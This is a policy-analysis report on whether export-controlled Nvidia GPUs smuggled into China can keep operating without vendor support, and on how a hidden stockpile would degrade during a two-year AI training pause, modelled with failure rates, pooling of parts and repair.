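### A rack used as collateral

In November 2026, Bloomberg found an Nvidia Blackwell rack, a GB300 NVL72, listed in loan documents from a Shanghai data center. Its article in The Business Times, *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), reports that a company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged the hardware to a bank for a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million. A second company had described a GB200 server at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen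 Huang, had once argued that Blackwell racks were too big to smuggle. A GB300 NVL72 is about two meters tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms.

Bloomberg looked up the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and traced it to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, according to Raw Story's *Nvidia's most powerful banned chips turn up at Chinese site* (2026). Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent the hardware.

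So Huang was wrong that a rack can't reach China. Its weight would matter even less if it were shipped in parts, as DeepSeek's servers reportedly were. But one rack is not evidence that many others reached China. It is also unclear what the bank accepted as collateral. A common estimate puts Blackwell systems at roughly $70,000 per GPU, or about $5 million per rack. A $14 million loan therefore suggests either that the company pledged other equipment too or that racks sell for far more in China.

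None of this equipment was well hidden. Its owners used it to borrow money, and some of the lenders had links to the state. If China joined a pause, an owner trying to evade it would have to avoid leaving loan records like these, and would probably lose access to ordinary loans.

### Presence, operation and training

Smuggled hardware can sit unused in a warehouse, and a working server may be running a chatbot instead of training a model. The evidence that the hardware is in use, and that it is used for training, varies a lot between cases.

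| Hardware | In China? | Running? | Training a large model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers worth $510 million | Alleged by US prosecutors | Not established | Not established |
| Nearly 400 servers at three companies | Yes, according to company filings | Not established | Not established |
| GB300 rack in Shanghai | Yes, according to loan documents | Installed, but use unknown | Not established |
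| 32 B300s on China Telecom's network | Probably | Yes | Not established |
| H100s and A100s in the repair trade | Yes | Yes, some for years | Not established |
| DeepSeek's Blackwells | Reported by anonymous sources | Yes, according to the same sources | Probably |

The China Telecom case has unusually good evidence that the chips were running. In *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*, Liu reports that Lava, an Israeli security company, found 32 B300s through monitoring systems linked to the state-owned company's network. HardverFokusz.hu's *Tiltott Nvidia chipeket találtak Kínában* (2026) reports that the data came from Nvidia's own monitoring tool, which somebody had left open without a password. The tool reads live data from the GPUs, so they must have been switched on with working drivers.

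Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Lava couldn't determine where the chips were. They could belong to one of China Telecom's customers. If a B300 is equivalent to about as many H100s as a B200 is, these 32 are equivalent to about 80 H100s. At half their theoretical speed, they could perform the draft treaty's 10²⁴ operations in about five months, but there is no evidence that anyone was using them for training.

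The best evidence of large-scale training concerns DeepSeek's V4 models, released in April 2026. The Information's sources said the company was using several thousand smuggled Blackwells to develop its next major model, presumably V4. The Trump administration separately alleged that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Blackwells at a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to Intelligibberish's *DeepSeek Shuts Out Nvidia from V4 Model, Gives Huawei Weeks-Long Head Start* (2026).

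There is now technical evidence about the type of chip. Before training begins, software fills a new model with random numbers whose pattern depends partly on how many processing cores the GPU has. Faint traces of this pattern remain in the finished model. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* describes a search for these traces in published models. Two V4 models and four others, from Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, matched Blackwell chips. Earlier models from the same companies matched the older H100 generation.

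The matches are very unlikely to be accidental. Unemployment Labs tried about 6 trillion combinations, so the best random match should be about 8 standard deviations above normal variation. The strongest match for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware.

Unemployment Labs estimates that each training run used roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwells for two to three months, based on the size of each model and the amount of text it processed. The same calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 GPUs for V3, consistent with the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported. But the traces identify only the hardware that created a model's starting values. A developer could in principle have created those values on a few Blackwells and trained on other hardware, though there is no obvious reason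 to do so.

A bigger problem is that the traces can't reveal a chip's location. Chinese companies can use Nvidia hardware in other countries, and the Wall Street Journal has reported a project in Malaysia with about 36,000 Blackwells for ByteDance. Four of the six models matched the GB200 or GB300, so they could have come from racks abroad that had Nvidia's full support. For DeepSeek, the claim that the chips were in China depends on anonymous sources and on an allegation from a government that wants to enforce its export controls. The claim is probably true, since the technical evidence fits the accounts, but nobody has proved it. DeepSeek also hasn't published failure records for these chips, so even a confirmed case would not show how much the lack of support hurt the company.

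### Nvidia's position on support

Nvidia has called using restricted products without its approved support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", according to the Reuters report *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, carried by BNN Bloomberg. Zuhair's *SuperMicro Allegedly Smuggled $2.5B in NVIDIA Chips to China With Fake Servers* reports that after the Supermicro charges in March 2026, Nvidia called diversion "a losing proposition across the board" and said it does not service diverted systems. Two months later, Nvidia told Gerut that diversion was "a recipe for failure" because systems were becoming so large and complex.

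Nvidia has an interest in saying this whether or not it is true, because if smuggled hardware were useless, the US Congress would have less reason to pass proposed laws that would require tracking of the company's chips. Still, Nvidia does provide services that an unauthorized buyer has to replace.

| Service | What an ordinary customer gets | What a holder can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | A new GPU for most defects, usually for three years | Repair the GPU, pool parts or buy another illegally |
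| Firmware and drivers | Fixes for known faults | Use public downloads or stay on an old version |
| Diagnostics | Manufacturer's tests and engineers | Use public tools, in-house staff or repair shops |
| Installation | Help with assembling and checking a large system | Rely on in-house staff or the seller |

Replacement is the hardest vendor service to do without, because a new GPU, unlike software, can't be downloaded. A stable cluster can keep running on the software it already has, though old firmware makes it somewhat less reliable. Delta's H100s had far fewer errors than its A100s, probably in part because of newer drivers.

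Public tools can handle some diagnostics, and the operator of the chips on China Telecom's network was evidently using one. These tools are less useful for faults that affect the whole cluster. DeepSeek needed engineers from AMD and Nvidia to find the bottleneck in its legally purchased A100 servers.

Nvidia doesn't always know that it is supporting a diverted system. Epoch AI cites a $120 million order that a gray-market broker arranged for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so big that Nvidia required an inspection, and its staff came to check that the equipment had been installed properly.

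Buyers' choices are some evidence against Nvidia's claim. Smuggled systems can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, and companies keep buying them without a warranty. Huawei's accelerators come with local support, yet Epoch AI's best guess in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) is that Chinese labs rarely use domestic chips to train large models from scratch. One exception is the delivery company Meituan, which says it trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators.

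Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimate that a GB300 has eight to ten times the training performance of one of Huawei's recent accelerators. A GB300 that stood idle half the time for lack of support would still do the work of four or five of those accelerators. The comparison with Huawei is of limited use, though, because Chinese companies may be doing their most important training on Nvidia hardware that they bought before the bans or rent abroad.

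### The repair trade

Other companies have started to offer the repairs that Nvidia does not. In July 2025, Reuters reported that around a dozen small Chinese companies were repairing Nvidia's AI chips. The two it interviewed worked mostly on H100s. Repairing and reselling these chips are both legal in China.

One of the two companies had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before it started on AI chips in late 2024. It now repairs up to 500 AI chips a month and charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) for each. Its advertising shows a room with space for 256 servers, where it tests repaired chips under conditions like those in a customer's data center. The other company, which used to rent out GPUs, can repair up to 200 a month and charges about 10% of the original price.

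The shops test software, repair fans, find and fix faults in circuit boards and GPU memory, and replace broken parts. At these prices, a repair costs roughly a tenth as much as a $25,000 accelerator, so Nvidia's economic argument looks weak for the faults that shops can fix.

The repair trade is also large compared with one hidden cluster's needs. If 3 to 10% of a thousand accelerators failed each year, the holder would have 30 to 100 to repair, which the larger shop could do in less than a week. Together the two shops could repair 8,400 a year, and a dozen of the same average size could repair about 50,000. Epoch AI's figures imply very roughly 300,000 smuggled chips in China by mid-2025, so the trade may have been able to repair about a sixth of them each year. However, the two shops may be bigger than most, and their monthly figures are maximums.

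Neither company said what share of the chips work after repair, and that share may matter more than the number of repairs. If 10% of a stockpile broke down each year and the shops could fix 80% of the broken chips, the permanent loss would be only 2% a year.

Reuters's industry sources said an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on use and maintenance. If that were the average for all GPUs, 20 to 50% would need repair each year. That is far higher than the rate at Blue Waters, whose operators replaced fewer than 3% of its GPUs in eight years. Repair shops mainly see GPUs that break, so their estimate probably describes those better than it describes a whole fleet. It may also reflect harsher conditions, since the sources said some of China's A100s and H100s had run around the clock for years and were failing more often.

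Two to five years is the time before a chip is repaired, and many repaired chips presumably return to use. Anyone who treats that figure as a chip's lifespan will overestimate how fast a stockpile shrinks, at least while repair is available.

### What repair shops cannot make

A repair shop can't make a new processor, HBM stack or Nvidia NVLink switch chip. Only a few companies in the world can produce the processors or the HBM, and they join the two in a single package with specialized equipment. When one of these parts fails, a shop has to take another from broken hardware, so some modules have to be given up to repair others.

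The repair shops may be least able to fix memory faults, which are among the most common serious faults. An experienced technician can replace the memory chips on a gaming GPU because they sit separately on the circuit board. The shops advertise memory repair for AI chips too, but it is unclear how often this works on HBM. Both of the H100s that Delta's operators replaced had memory faults, and HBM caused more interruptions than any other part in Meta's recent training job.

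Faults on the circuit board are more likely to be repairable. Most of Titan's GPU failures probably came from a defective resistor, a small part that a good electronics shop could plausibly replace. The skills needed to repair boards and power circuits are common in Shenzhen, where both companies are based. Those skills should also apply to a server's baseboard, as long as its NVLink chips still work.

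The Reuters report mainly covers A100s and H100s. There is no public evidence that independent shops can repair a liquid-cooled 72-GPU rack, or that anyone has kept one running for long without the manufacturer's help. Nvidia's argument about growing complexity is therefore more convincing for its newest products.

### China's older A100s

The A100 had been on the market for more than two years when the US banned its sale to China in September 2022. Many Chinese companies already owned A100s legally, and these have probably gone longer without Nvidia's support than any other restricted accelerators.

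DeepSeek's Fire-Flyer 2, which has about 10,000 A100 cards, is the best-described cluster in this position. The hedge fund High-Flyer built it in 2021, two years before DeepSeek emerged from the fund. In 2024 DeepSeek published training results from the cluster, including tests with Llama, which Meta first released in 2023, so the cluster was still training models after the ban. There seems to be no public count of cards that have failed permanently. The cluster was also relatively easy to maintain, because its cards fit ordinary servers and originally had no NVLink.

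Owners of A100s in China can still send a broken one to a repair shop or buy a smuggled replacement. An effective global pause would close the black market and make repair shops risky to use. Owners would then have to hire their own technicians and rely on spare parts they already had.

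## A two-year estimate for a stockpile without resupply

Suppose someone has 10,000 H100s in 1,250 eight-GPU servers when a pause begins, and can't obtain another part for two years. If the working GPUs fail permanently at a constant annual rate *r*, the share still working after *t* years is

*S*(*t*) = exp(−*rt*)

At a failure rate of 3% a year, about 9,420 GPUs would still work after two years. Chance alone would change that number by only about 50 in either direction, so the estimate's accuracy depends almost entirely on whether the rate is right and whether the failures are independent. A constant rate is a simplification, but it fits data from the Delta supercomputer, where Cui and colleagues found no clear trend in GPU errors over two and a half years.

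### Choosing the failure rates

The fleet records support three rates: 0.5% a year for healthy machines, 3% for harder conditions, and 10% for a stockpile with a serious defect.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses a depreciation rate of 30% a year, drawn from the Titan study. That rate covers hardware that has become outdated as well as hardware that has broken. Both matter to an investor, but only breakage reduces the amount of computing a hidden cluster can do during a pause, because an outdated H100 still performs as many operations as before. The 30% rate is still useful as a stress test.

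| Annual failure rate | GPUs still working after two years | Servers with all 8 GPUs working | Racks with all 72 GPUs working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 92% | 49% |
| 3% | 94% | 62% | 1% |
| 10% | 82% | 20% | Almost none |
| 30% | 55% | 1% | Almost none |

### Pooling parts

The third column shows what happens if the operators abandon a server as soon as one of its GPUs fails. All eight GPUs then have to survive, so the share of servers left after two years is

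exp(−2*r*)⁸ = exp(−16*r*)

Losing a whole server whenever one of its eight GPUs fails has the same effect as multiplying the failure rate by eight. At 3% a year, 773 servers would still be complete after two years, with about 6,200 GPUs in them. Another 3,200 working GPUs would sit unused beside broken ones. If the operators moved working GPUs into the gaps, they would have 1,177 complete servers.

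Pooling parts therefore matters more than most of the uncertainty about failure rates. A holder who pools parts loses an extra 12 percentage points of the stockpile if the failure rate is 10% rather than 3%. At a 3% failure rate, a holder who doesn't pool loses 32 points more than one who does.

The work is modest. At 3% a year, the operators would need to move about 500 GPUs in two years, or five a week. If they broke one in ten, they would lose only about 50 more GPUs, or 0.5% of the stockpile.

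The estimate without pooling is probably somewhat too pessimistic, because it assumes that failures are spread randomly across servers. In Lablup's log, five of the ten traceable GPU failures were on two servers. If GPUs always failed in pairs on the same server, 79% of servers would still be complete after two years at the 3% rate, instead of 62%.

Pooling also works reasonably well in a mixed stockpile if the holder has enough servers of each type. In a batch of ten identical servers, four or five of the 80 GPUs would fail in two years at a 3% annual failure rate. The remaining GPUs could almost always fill nine servers, keeping 90% of the batch in use. A holder with only one or two servers of each type would gain little from pooling.

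The operators could also keep using a server that has only seven working GPUs. But ordinary software usually splits each layer into equal parts, and a model designed for eight GPUs often doesn't divide evenly by seven, so they might have to use only four of them. Arfeen and colleagues, from Nvidia and Carnegie Mellon University, developed software that can split the model differently across damaged groups of GPUs than across healthy ones. A damaged group processes less text in each step, so the healthy groups don't wait for it. In tests of a prototype, reconciling the different splits slowed healthy groups by less than 1%. In simulations, the whole cluster lost about 3% of its throughput even with a very high share of failed GPUs.

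This takes some spare memory. In the earlier example of a 30-billion-parameter model, each of the eight GPUs holds 60 gigabytes of training state. With seven, each would hold about 69 gigabytes, leaving 11 of its 80 for activations instead of 20, and a larger model might not fit.

### Why a fault costs more in a 72-GPU rack

When GPUs have to work in groups, a single failure can stop the whole group, so larger groups lose more capacity. If a fraction *f* of GPUs has failed at random, the share of groups of *n* GPUs with no failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 0.1% of GPUs out of service, 99% of the cluster is available if GPUs work in groups of eight, but only 94% if they work in groups of 64.

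Arfeen and colleagues got the same 94% in a simulation of 32,000 GPUs. Using the Llama 3 failure rate, they found that more than 0.1% of the GPUs were out of service for 81% of a 15-day period. The cluster would need about 2,500 spare GPUs to run at full size all the time with its GPUs in groups of 64.

The simulation assumes that operators fix hardware faults within three to five days. Without resupply, at a permanent failure rate of 3% a year, the share of failed GPUs would pass 0.1% in about 12 days and keep rising. After two years, only 2% of 64-GPU groups would have no failed GPU.

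An operator would keep using a rack worth millions of dollars after one GPU failed. A more realistic plan is to train on 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and keep the other eight as spares, which reduces the rack's usable capacity by 11% from the first day. If 3% of GPUs fail each year, 98% of racks would still have at least 64 working GPUs after two years. At a 10% annual failure rate, fewer than a tenth of racks would.

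The estimate also assumes that the operators can switch off a single bad GPU. The GPUs in a GB200 rack sit in trays of four. If each failure put a whole tray out of use, only 23% of racks would still have at least 64 working GPUs after two years at a 3% annual failure rate. Swapping trays between identical racks would help, but the operators might not have many racks. A B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so 56 racks would match the stockpile of 10,000 H100s. A fault in one rack's shared cooling or NVLink equipment could therefore stop almost 2% of the cluster at once. Public data doesn't show how often such faults happen.

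### Which part runs out first

A GPU also needs a working host, meaning everything else in the server, including the baseboard. If 5% of hosts fail permanently each year, 90% remain after two years, leaving 1,131 hosts with room for about 9,050 GPUs.

When the holder pools parts, whichever part fails faster limits the cluster. At a GPU failure rate of 3%, hosts are the limit, and about 370 working GPUs would have no host, though they could serve as spares. At 10%, GPUs are the limit, and the 8,190 still working would fill only 1,023 of the hosts.

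The 5% is an assumption, because there seem to be no good figures on how often GPU servers need to be scrapped. Salpekar and colleagues' log of Meta's 32,000-GPU job provides a rough check. It covers about 800 server-years and lists 30 interruptions from solid-state drives, two from system memory and two from cooling, or about 4% per server-year. Adding the 122 that they attribute to PCIe devices (parts connected through a server's standard internal slots) raises this to 19%.

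Both numbers are counts of interruptions, many of which didn't destroy any hardware. A firmware bug caused a growing number of the drive failures, and some of the PCIe faults were in the GPUs. But the log doesn't list baseboards separately and leaves out faults that didn't stop the run.

If hosts failed permanently at 20% a year, only 838 would remain, with room for 6,700 GPUs. Hosts would then be the limit in every case except the 30% stress test. That rate of permanent failure seems unlikely for a large stockpile, because the operators can repair one host with drives, fans and power supplies from another. Switches and transceivers should last longer than hosts or GPUs.

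### Total output

The number of GPUs left at the end is a poor measure of what the cluster could do, because those that fail in the second year will already have done most of their work. A better measure is the average share in service over the two years:

*a* = (1 − exp(−2*r*)) / (2*r*)

Counting only GPU failures, the average share of GPUs still working over the two years is 99.5% at an annual failure rate of 0.5%, 97% at 3%, 91% at 10%, and 75% at 30%. If 5% of hosts fail each year, host failures limit the average to 95% at the two lowest GPU failure rates.

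At 400 trillion operations per second each, a typical speed in a well-run cluster, 10,000 H100s with no failures or interruptions would perform

10⁴ × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (6.3 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations

in two years. This is less than half of what the draft treaty's method would give, because the drafters assumed faster 8-bit arithmetic.

Interruptions reduce the total further. A cluster of this size would stop about every five hours at the Llama 3 rate. If saving a checkpoint takes five minutes and restarting takes ten, the run makes progress about 80% of the time. The table accounts for this lost time and assumes that 5% of hosts fail each year.

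| Annual GPU failure rate | Operations in two years, with pooling | Without pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 3% | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 10% | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 30% | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 0.4 × 10²⁶ |

For comparison, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train. With pooling, the hidden cluster could exceed 10²⁶ operations even in the stress test. The worst case without pooling is below 10²⁶ but still 40 times the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴.

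With pooling, the cluster would pass 10²⁶ operations after about 12 months at a GPU failure rate of 3%, and after about 14 months at 30%. Much of its decline over the two years would therefore come after the training run was complete.

The holder might still be unable to build a model as good as Claude. Anthropic's figure leaves out the experiments before a final training run, which the holder would have to run on the same GPUs. If experiments took half the computing, slightly less than 10²⁶ operations would remain in the 3% case. A poor network that halved training speed would have the same effect. The holder would also need training methods as efficient as Anthropic's.

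### With and without a repair industry

If repairers can fix a share *q* of failed parts, the rate of permanent loss falls from *r* to *r*(1 − *q*). The table compares three holders after two years, again with 5% of hosts failing each year. The holder with access to a repair trade recovers 80% of failed GPUs and hosts.

| Annual GPU failure rate | Repair and pooling | Pooling only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
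| 3% | 98% | 90% | 56% |
| 10% | 96% | 82% | 18% |
| 30% | 89% | 55% | 1% |

Repair makes little difference at a 3% annual failure rate, because pooling alone keeps 90% of the cluster in use. It matters more if the hardware is bad and 10% of GPUs fail each year. The holder would then have roughly 1,000 GPUs to repair annually, about two months' work for the larger of the two Chinese repair shops that Reuters interviewed.

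But a repair success rate of 80% may be too optimistic. In Meta's log, HBM caused 155 of the 214 interruptions that began in a GPU. If permanent failures have the same causes in the same proportions, and the shops can't fix HBM, they could repair at most 28% of failed GPUs. At a failure rate of 10% a year, 87% of the GPUs would remain after two years, only slightly more than the 82% without any repair.

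The difference between holders may therefore depend more on having people who can move GPUs safely and fix the boards around them than on repairing the GPUs themselves. A state with an electronics industry could assign such people to its cluster. A private group in a country without one would have to recruit or train them, and its estimate might fall between the last two columns.

### Wear and age

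The assumption of a constant failure rate could be badly wrong if the GPUs are about to wear out. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reports a claim that data-center GPUs last only one to three years. The claim comes from an unnamed person who said they were an AI architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and the outlet couldn't verify their identity.

Suppose the claim is true and failures are spread evenly between the ages of one and three years. If the GPUs were new when the pause began, half would still work after two years, and an average of 88% would be working over that period. This is better than the 30% case because none would fail in the first year. If the GPUs were already two years old, all of them would fail within a year. An average of 25% would be working over the two years, and the cluster would perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations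 after allowing for interruptions.

The evidence on old accelerators makes such a short life unlikely. According to Goedecke, Google has said its eight-year-old TPUs are running at full utilization, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. Neither statement gives a failure rate, and Amazon may have replaced GPUs inside those servers. But both companies would have noticed if most of their accelerators had failed within three years.

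The same anonymous source recommended lower utilization to make the GPUs last longer. In the earlier tests, a 400-watt power limit reduced an H100 to 82% of its full speed. In the 3% case, GPU failures reduce output by only about 3%, so giving up 18% to prevent them would lower total output. Even at 30% a year, a power limit that prevented every failure would raise average output only from 75% to 82%. Operators with enough power and cooling should probably run the GPUs at close to full speed.

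### Heat and shared defects

*Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) found that Titan's GPUs lasted longer in cooler positions before losing contact with the server. Those in the bottom cage of each cabinet, the coolest, lasted about 1.9 times as long as those in the top cage, and those in the middle cage 1.3 times as long. In some cabinets more than 15% of GPUs failed this way, compared with 6% across the machine. *SSH-Net* (2026), which used a neural network to predict failures from the same records, found the same ranking of cages for memory errors.

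These differences are large but probably not decisive. If GPUs last half as long, their failure rate roughly doubles. Moving a whole cluster from Titan's coolest conditions to its warmest might therefore raise the annual failure rate from 3% to almost 6%, leaving 89% of the GPUs after two years instead of 94%.

A defect shared by a whole batch, like Titan's faulty resistors, could do more damage. Suppose one destroys a quarter of the stockpile within a few weeks. Ignoring other failures, the average share in service over two years is 81% if this happens in month 6 and 94% if it happens in month 18. Either way, the remaining 7,500 GPUs could fill 937 servers, but if the failures are spread at random, only about 125 servers would still have all eight GPUs working. A holder who could manage in an ordinary year without pooling working GPUs into full servers could lose nine-tenths of the cluster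 after such a defect.

### Losing skilled staff

A holder could also lose the people who keep the cluster running. If the only technicians able to move GPUs were gone after one year, the average share in service over two years would fall from 95% to 90% in the 3% case, and from 91% to 78% in the 10% case. The loss is fairly small because the cluster would already have had a year of good maintenance.

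Slower restarts would be more serious, because a cluster of 10,000 GPUs stops so often. The table shows the share of time the cluster would spend making progress, at the Llama 3 rate of interruptions and with five-minute checkpoints. The last column assumes the operators divide the cluster into ten groups that can continue without each other.

| Time to restart | One run on 10,000 GPUs | Ten groups of 1,000 |
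|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 6 hours | 38% | 84% |
| 2 days | 8% | 49% |

In the 3% case, a single run would perform about 9 × 10²⁵ operations in two years with a six-hour restart, just below the Anthropic yardstick, and 2 × 10²⁵ with a two-day restart. Splitting the cluster avoids most of this loss, though training ten copies of the model separately would make the result somewhat worse.

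The groups still need people to restart them. If each restart took six hours, one of the ten groups would be down on average, keeping a single team busy almost around the clock. If each took two days, about five groups would be down at once, and the 49% estimate holds only if each has its own team.

Good software can do some of this work. Salpekar and colleagues tested Meta's diagnostic tool by causing about 1,500 failures. It identified the faulty server in 97.8% of cases, and a full analysis takes less than five seconds even on 32,000 GPUs. But Meta's engineers built the tool around the company's own communication software, so a holder would need similar expertise at the start, even if fewer people could run the cluster afterward.

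### Would failures limit a run without spare parts?

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* argues that failures won't prevent training runs much larger than today's. It starts from the Llama 3 log, which implies one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of a million GPUs would have a failure every three minutes.

Hardware failures limit the size of a cluster when they come as often as it can save a checkpoint. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's storage could save the Llama model in about 2.5 seconds, and failures would come that often only in a cluster of about 70 million GPUs. If the GPUs kept copies of each other's data in their own memory instead, saving would take 0.32 seconds, and the limit would rise to about 560 million. Larger clusters would normally train larger models, which take longer to save, but they would also have more network bandwidth. Allowing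 for both, Epoch AI finds no practical upper limit on cluster size.

This part of the argument doesn't depend on spare parts. A run can resume from a checkpoint on fewer GPUs, as long as the software can redistribute the work and enough memory remains for the model. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs is thousands of times smaller than the lowest of Epoch AI's limits. But the calculation leaves out restart time, and slow restarts would be the biggest problem for a poorly staffed cluster.

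Replacing failed servers is a different matter. Epoch AI calculates the number of spare servers needed as

spares = failures per day × days to replace each server

Assuming 20 server failures an hour and one day to replace each, a cluster of a million GPUs in 125,000 servers needs 480 spare servers, or about 0.4% of the cluster (Epoch AI gives 0.3%). This calculation depends on replacements continuing to arrive. Without resupply, each permanent failure uses up a spare, so no fixed number of spares is enough for an indefinite pause.

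For a cluster of 1,250 servers, the same calculation gives about five spares. Most of the failures in Epoch AI's estimate need only a restart or a reset. If they were all permanent, the spares would be gone in a day and half of the cluster in six months. At a permanent failure rate of 3%, the cluster would lose about 300 GPUs a year, and the 40 GPUs in the five spare servers would last seven weeks.

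A reserve large enough to keep the number of GPUs constant for the full two years would be larger but still feasible, at about 6% of the stockpile, or 10% if hosts fail at 5% a year. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, reports that experienced cloud providers with clusters of more than 4,000 GPUs keep 2 to 6% of their servers as spares in normal operation. The holder doesn't need a reserve, however. A run that can shrink as servers fail gets more work out of the same stockpile, because every GPU is in use from the start.

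Epoch AI also bases its failure rate on Meta's cluster in its stable period, which leaves out early failures and wear-out. For disasters such as fires and earthquakes, Epoch AI's analysis relies on checkpoints in remote storage. Those would save the holder's model, but the holder could not replace the destroyed GPUs.

Epoch AI's conclusion therefore holds for a two-year pause if the holder can pool parts and restart quickly. In a much longer pause, the lack of replacements would matter more. With hosts failing at 5% a year, the cluster would take about 14 years to shrink by half, though its GPUs might wear out before then. At 30% a year, it would take a little over two years.
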